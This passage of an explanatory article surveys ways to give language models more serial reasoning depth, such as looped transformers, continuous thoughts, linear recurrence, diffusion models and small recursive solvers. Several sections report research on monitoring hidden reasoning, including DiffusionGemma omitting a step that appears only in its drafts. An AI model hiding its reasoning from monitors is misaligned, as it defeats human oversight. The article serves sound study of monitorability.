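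| Average accuracy | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro 1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Stabilised training | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

They trace the problem to the way layers update their vectors. In most designs, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the vectors can keep growing with every loop. After twice the usual number of loops, the layers receive vectors unlike any they saw in training. Rescaling the vectors after each addition limits their size, but in small models that had learned to add four-digit numbers, the vectors then tended to settle into values that produced a wrong answer.

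The working state should settle on the right answer and stay there. Whether it stays depends on whether the repeated block amplifies or shrinks small disturbances. After eight loops, a disturbance that grows by a factor of 1.5 per loop is about 26 times as large, while one that halves each loop has shrunk to less than half a per cent of its original size. The stabilised training penalises amplifying disturbances and varies the number of loops at random. Small models trained this way stayed at 100 per cent on addition however many loops they ran. The method only partly solved the problem for Ouro, a real language model, which became more stable but still lost almost nine points between four loops and eight.

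Performance fell even more sharply from two loops to three in a family of programming models. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, using one to four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in software projects, the model with one loop solved 43.0 per cent of tasks, the model with two solved 64.4 per cent, and the model with three solved 27.6 per cent.

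These models are unusual in that, in the second pass, each position receives the first-pass result of the position before it instead of its own. This lets the passes for neighbouring tokens run at the same time, so extra loops add little delay, but each loop starts from slightly mismatched information. The researchers found that the mismatch stayed about the same from loop to loop, while the useful changes shrank after the second. Their result is a warning about this design, but it does not establish that two loops are best for looped models in general. Huang and colleagues repeated their model's middle layers eight times, and Huginn runs with many more loops.

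### Inkling 2 Mini

On 20 November 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times, which gives 48 layer applications, as in the hypothetical model above. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. It needs about 20 GB of memory and can run on a laptop.

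Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Inkling 2 Mini the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, a standard model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini generated about 38 per cent more tokens per task but, by the company's estimate, used about 2.8 times less computation. Much of that saving must come from its mixture-of-experts design, because looping on its own increases computation per token.

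Thinking Machines says that looping lets the model reach answers in fewer tokens. The comparison with Qwen does not settle this, since the two models differ in size, design and training. A research version released alongside the model provides better evidence because it can run with different numbers of loops. Its parameters stay the same however many loops it runs, so differences in size and training data cannot explain a change in its scores.

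One of the measures is a time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks as the time people need to do them. Researchers time people on a range of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of 37 seconds has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 37 seconds. The horizon does not measure how long the model takes.

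When answering directly, the research version had a time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a separate test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it was trained with. More loops also made it better at searching a network described in a long prompt, a task related to graph connectivity. They did not improve its results on four tests of factual knowledge, two of them about images.

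This is some of the clearest evidence that greater depth helps a language model reason before it produces text. As Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found in other models, the gains were large on reasoning and small or absent on recall. Unlike Ouro, the model did not collapse beyond the range of loop counts used in training, at least on the serial test. This may be because it was trained with varying numbers of loops, which Yang, Han and colleagues found makes looped models more robust.

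The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, a model that has learned to spread its work over several loops may do worse with one pass than a standard model, so the starting figure of 16 seconds may be too low. Second, each loop adds both total computation and serial depth, and either could contribute to the gain. Giving the model a similar amount of extra computation through filler tokens, which add only parallel work, would help separate their effects.

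The gain is modest in absolute terms. Even with three passes, the horizon is well under a minute, so a task that takes a person an hour still requires written steps.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. The report alarmed AI safety researchers because people cannot monitor reasoning as easily when a model does not write it down, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

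Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to this report by saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further details when asked.

The statement implies a limit on looping but is compatible with several designs. Astra could have half as many layers as GPT-4 and run them all up to four times, or it could have twice as many layers and run each one once. In either case, a direct answer from Astra would have at most about twice the serial depth of one from GPT-4, so depth alone is unlikely to account for the large difference in what the two models can do.

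Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, partly because the technique has done well in research, but thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's success.

Raschka also doubts that looping explains why Astra writes shorter chains of thought. Astra reaches the same accuracy as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer tokens, though it does not always write less. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and writes less text to correct them, whatever its architecture. The same difference exists within the previous generation, where the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results.

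Thinking Machines found, however, that the chain of thought in the research version of Inkling 2 Mini grew shorter as the number of loops increased, though it stayed readable. The model's parameters did not change, so looping can shorten written reasoning without any change in training. Looping is therefore a plausible contributor in Astra's case, if Astra is looped at all. To find out how much it contributes, OpenAI would have to run Astra with different numbers of loops and compare the length of its reasoning at equal accuracy.

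## What other changes have been proposed?

Looping adds depth within a single token's forward pass. Other proposals change what a model carries from one pass to the next, or have a different program do part of the work.

### Continuous thoughts

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model turns its final-layer vector into one token and discards most of the information in the vector. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips this conversion and uses the vector directly as the input to the next pass. After a set number of these vectors, or "thoughts", the model goes back to writing text.

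A thought adds the same serial depth as a written token. GPT-2, the 12-layer model used in the experiments, needs seven passes to produce six thoughts and start its answer, so it applies 84 layers in sequence. But a thought can pass more information to the next step because it is a vector, which could represent several possible next steps, while a token represents only one.

The model learns this gradually, training first on written solutions. Then one or two thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. Hao and colleagues compared the trained model with several alternatives on school word problems (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model follows statements such as "every dax is a wug" to decide which of two categories something belongs to.

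| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Gradual training with blank tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual training with neither | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, the gradual training explains nearly all of the lead over written reasoning, since blank tokens do almost as well as the thoughts. On GSM8K, the thoughts themselves seem to help, since they add ten points over blank tokens, but they still do worse than written steps.

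Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether the thoughts matter on ProsQA by removing them from four fine-tuned models. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first thought, which suggests the models found it in a single pass and then copied it from one thought to the next. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) similarly found that disturbing the thoughts had little effect on the answer.

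By contrast, models trained from scratch to use thoughts relied on them. A two-layer model trained this way on a simpler version of the puzzles got 94.5 per cent right with its thoughts and 13.8 per cent without them. The thoughts also showed signs of holding several candidate steps at once. The method can therefore work as intended, but fine-tuning an existing language model does not reliably produce this behaviour.

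Continuous thoughts also replace long written solutions less well than short ones. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) trained small models to use continuous thoughts in place of written solutions of different lengths. When the solutions were about 25 or 62 tokens long, continuous thoughts came fairly close to the accuracy of written reasoning. With realistic solutions of about 350 tokens, they reached only around 35 per cent of that accuracy, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

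Results are improving, however. *CALR* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 thoughts scored 55.7 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. As a rough comparison, Kurtulush found that the older Qwen 2.5 7B scored 84 per cent on the larger MATH benchmark with a written chain of thought.

Training with continuous thoughts is also slow because each thought depends on the one before. Training with six thoughts takes seven passes, one after another, whereas a model can train on every position of a written solution at once because the text already exists. Yerram and colleagues avoid this by defining a thought as the average of several tokens' vectors from a written solution, but their faster method did no better on the realistic solutions.

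### Recurrence from token to token

A transformer has no fixed place to keep a running record of a changing situation. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out that each update must go in a higher layer than the last, until the model runs out of layers, because the lower layers at later positions cannot use what the upper layers have worked out. In their example, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave footwear advice for a river bank, then answered that he was highly likely to find a cash machine there.

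A recurrent network instead keeps a state that it updates with every token. Older recurrent networks allow almost any update, so their serial depth grows with the text. The drawback is that they must work through training text one token at a time. Newer "linear" recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, restrict the form of the update so that training can run in parallel. With a state h that is a single number, the update is:

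new h = a × h + b

The numbers a and b depend on the current token. Two updates in a row amount to one update of the same form:

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, as in the balanced tree for permutations.

The restriction limits what the network can do even on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple solution. The state starts at 0. For a 1, the network uses a = −1 and b = 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For a 0, it uses a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the state unchanged. On the string 1011, the state goes to 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means the number of 1s is odd.

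Standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet do not allow the negative value. If a is ½ and b is 1 whenever the network reads a 1, a run of 1s gives the states 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. After enough steps, rounding makes the states for odd and even counts identical. If a is 1, the state counts the 1s, and the count eventually exceeds what a number of fixed precision can hold.

In real networks, the state has many numbers and a matrix replaces a. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the direction. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network of finite precision cannot solve parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are positive or zero. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* explains that the negative eigenvalue must also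 change with the token, because otherwise the state would flip on 0s as well as 1s.

Parity is in TC0, so it is an easy test in theory. Tracking permutations of five objects is harder, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that common designs, including Mamba, stay within TC0 just as transformers do. DeltaNet can go further because its matrix, I − βkkᵀ, mixes the entries of the state. Here I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Doubling β, so that it can reach 2, allows eigenvalues down to −1. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two entries of the state. Any permutation is a series of swaps, so the network can keep track of the objects' order.

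This small change barely affects the compute needed for training. Grazzi and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and saw no loss of stability. A fixed-size state still cannot hold everything in a long text, and attention is much better at looking up earlier details, so many developers combine the two.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid matched the original model's MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. The paper also proves that, if TC0 and NC1 are different, a hybrid can solve a problem that neither type of layer can solve alone. The problem resembles running a program that repeatedly swaps variables and then uses one of them to look up an item in a long list.

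Better state tracking may not explain the gain on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was slightly worse than the original at code, where tracking variables ought to help most, and it moved slightly ahead only after a second stage. Several released hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, leave out the negative eigenvalues but still save memory. In Olmo Hybrid, for example, a recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB regardless of text length, while an efficient attention layer stores 128 MiB for about 32,000 tokens of text.

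Linear recurrence also cannot provide unlimited serial depth, because a computer can always combine the updates in a shallow tree. For depth to grow with every token, a model has to send its upper-layer results through a nonlinear network again. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a design whose longest path grows by 48 layers with each token. Part of the network must then process training text sequentially, and Zhang has not yet shown that the design improves reasoning. In *Latent Lattice Language Models*, Duggal, Wu and colleagues describe a design that carries a separate state at each layer from one token to the next. In a 406-million-parameter model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, from 15.41 to 14.40. That is a clear improvement, but it does not show how well the model tracks a long series of changes.

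### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes a whole block of text at once and revises it repeatedly. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens. In each pass, every position can use information from every other position, including later ones. The model keeps the tokens it predicts with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. It moves on to the next block when its predictions settle, or after 48 passes.

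Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of about 12 passes per block, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. The model produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The developers converted it from an existing Gemma 4 model, using less than 10 per cent of that model's training tokens. The converted model is faster but somewhat less capable than the original.

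Revision lets the model use later reasoning to correct an earlier answer. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. It first answered 9, then changed this to the correct answer, 8, as it developed the explanation later in the block. A standard model could not have changed an answer it had already written. But DiffusionGemma sometimes becomes too certain of a wrong answer and does not change it.

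The method may reduce serial depth in long calculations. A standard model writes 256 tokens in 256 passes, and each pass can build on the token before. DiffusionGemma usually uses about 12 passes for the same amount of text. Engels and colleagues found that the model could not predict more than one number ahead in a Collatz sequence, where each number determines the next.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a matching result for a related type of model that starts with blanks instead of random tokens. In the paper's idealised setting, these models have the same power as looped transformers with extra padding tokens, and each revision acts like one loop. A number of revisions proportional to log n is enough for any finite automaton. With a fixed number of revisions, the models can do no more than a standard transformer. They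 can reproduce a chain of thought, but longer chains need more revisions.

DiffusionGemma also makes it harder to say which parts of the reasoning people can read. Between passes, it carries forward the draft tokens and a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens. The upper bound on opaque serial depth is 608,016 operations if the drafts and vectors count as unreadable, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times, if they count as readable. The higher figure assumes all 48 passes, and Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of that figure.

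They give good reasons for preferring the lower figure. When they reduced each vector to the few tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, the model did just as well on mathematics, science and programming tests. Most of those tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. In tests, a monitor could follow DiffusionGemma's reasoning about as well as Gemma's.

The final text can still omit a step the model used. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the step was visible only in the drafts. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training could make the vectors in future models harder to read.

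### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by revising its answer. It has two small transformer modules. The lower one updates its state several times, then the upper one updates once, and this cycle repeats within each round. The model can run up to 16 rounds, carrying its state from each round to the next. Each module has four layers, and the two modules run a total of six times per round, so a puzzle can pass through 384 layers.

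*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that saves memory by sending the learning signal back through only the last update of each module. The model also receives a correction after every round, so it learns to improve an unfinished answer.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles and 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, has one two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

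In August 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The two-level design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points. Repeated revision contributed much more, with the first extra round alone adding about 13 points. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that the upper module contributes little. It reports that HRM's method for deciding when to stop does not improve its answers, and that running every round works best.

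The Foundation also found that HRM learned mostly from the example grids of the puzzles it was tested on. When trained on those examples alone, it scored 31 per cent on the public set, compared with 41 per cent normally. Every solver receives the examples, so training on them is legitimate, but a language model normally sees them only in its prompt.

HRM and TRM are also larger than they seem. They store a trained vector for each puzzle and for each rotated or recoloured version of it. According to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), these vectors contain about 449 million parameters in each model, which is over 98 per cent of TRM's total. The model has no such vector for a new puzzle until it trains on that puzzle.

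*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) notes that HRM could not read or write ordinary text either. These networks are good evidence that repeated revision can make up for small size on a narrow task, but their scores do not show that the same design would reason well in general.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun's own proposal, which he set out in a 2022 position paper, is to separate the model of the world from the search for a plan. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a vector s. A predictor P then estimates how an action a would change it:

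next s = P(s, a)

To plan, the system searches for the sequence of actions that brings the predicted vector s closest to the goal vector. It can search longer on harder problems, which addresses LeCun's complaint that language models use the same amount of computation for every token.

LeCun calls the approach a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The system predicts the vector for the next observation instead of the observation itself, so a model of a drive through a wood does not have to predict how every leaf moves. The encoder, which produces the vectors, may learn to give every observation the same one. Predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless, so training needs some way to keep the vectors for different observations distinct.

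Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, tested the idea on robots. Researchers first trained a model on more than a million hours of video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of many random action sequences, keeps the sequences with the best predicted results, and samples new ones near them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action and the system plans again.

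In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. But these success rates are based on only ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, and the researchers gave the system pictures of the intermediate stages, so it did not have to plan the whole task.

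In March 2026, LeCun and colleagues described LeWorldModel, which has about 15 million parameters and can train on one graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than systems based on large pretrained models on fairly simple simulated tasks. These results are advances in control and show that planning with learned predictions works over short periods. They do not yet show that the approach can handle mathematics or long plans, which language models now do well. A search can also exploit errors in the predictor by choosing actions that work in its predictions but not in reality.

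### Verifiers, code and voting

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo framework, from 2024, adds programs that check a language model's output. The model proposes a plan, and a verifier tests it and reports any errors, such as picking up a block that has another on top. The model then tries again with this report in its prompt. This repeats until the plan passes every check or the system runs out of attempts.

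A verifier can check a model's plans and reject the bad ones. If the verifier is correct, any plan it accepts is correct too, but the model still has to produce one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of small Blocksworld problems, but only about 10 per cent on the disguised version.

Kambhampati argued that a language model could not check plans itself, and early tests supported this, because models often approved faulty plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got much better results by telling the model to check each action's preconditions and write down the state that followed. With up to ten rounds of criticism and revision, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent on problems with three to five blocks, but only from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent on delivery problems with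 up to eight packages.

A verifier can also help during training. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) used one to find where a model's attempts went wrong, then trained the model to return to the last step from which it could still succeed. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on Blocksworld and by 72.7 points on a maze-like task in which dead ends become visible only after several moves.

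Another option is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. A few lines of code can carry out billions of sequential steps. In a 2022 test called PAL ("program-aided language models"), OpenAI's Codex wrote programs to solve school word problems. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell from 66 to less than 25 per cent with a written chain of thought, but only from 72 to about 61 per cent with programs. The model must still describe the problem correctly, which was the main difficulty when Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini translate corridor problems for a planner.

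MAKER, a system that Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described in 2025, instead gives almost every step to a language model. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In each call, the model receives only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returns the next move and the new position. The system runs the model several times for each move and accepts the first answer to lead by a set number of votes. It also discards badly formatted or unusually long replies, which are more likely to be wrong.

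If each reply is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of accepting the right answer is at least:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose one reply in 500 is wrong. Without voting, a million moves would contain about 2,100 errors. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces this to about four. Requiring a lead of three reduces the chance of any error in the whole solution to less than 1 per cent.

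MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, so such a model can take part in a very long calculation if the system around it corrects errors. LeCun's compounding formula does not apply when each step gets enough votes. However, people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result shows reliable execution, not planning. Many real tasks do not divide as neatly. The method also took more than three million calls to the model, because every move needed three votes.

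### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Serial depth | Training cost | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts | One full pass per thought | High, since thoughts must come in order | Mostly short mathematics and logic problems |
| Linear recurrence | Slightly more than a transformer | Similar to a transformer | General text |
| Full recurrence | Grows with every token | High, since training text must go in order | Little evidence so far |
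| Diffusion | Up to 48 passes per block in DiffusionGemma | Low when it starts from a trained model | General text |
| HRM and TRM | Hundreds of layers | Low, but new puzzles need more training | Puzzles on a grid |
| JEPA world models | Grows with the length of the plan and the search | From a few hours on one chip to a million hours of video | Robots and simulations |
| LLM-Modulo | Grows with the number of attempts | None | Problems with a reliable verifier |
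| Code execution | Limited only by running time | None for a model that can program | Problems the model can express as a program |
| MAKER | Grows with the number of steps | None | Problems that people can split into small steps |

Changes inside the network involve a tradeoff between serial depth and training efficiency. Linear recurrence is efficient to train because a computer can process the whole text in parallel, but this parallelism also limits its serial depth. Full recurrence and continuous thoughts remove that limit but lose parallel training. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's conjecture that any architecture as parallel as a transformer will have similar limits.

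Outside programs avoid the conflict because the extra steps happen after training. For example, to apply a hash function 500 times, a model with continuous thoughts would need at least several hundred passes and would have to compute each hash correctly. A model that can run code only has to write a short loop, which an ordinary computer would finish in a fraction of a second.
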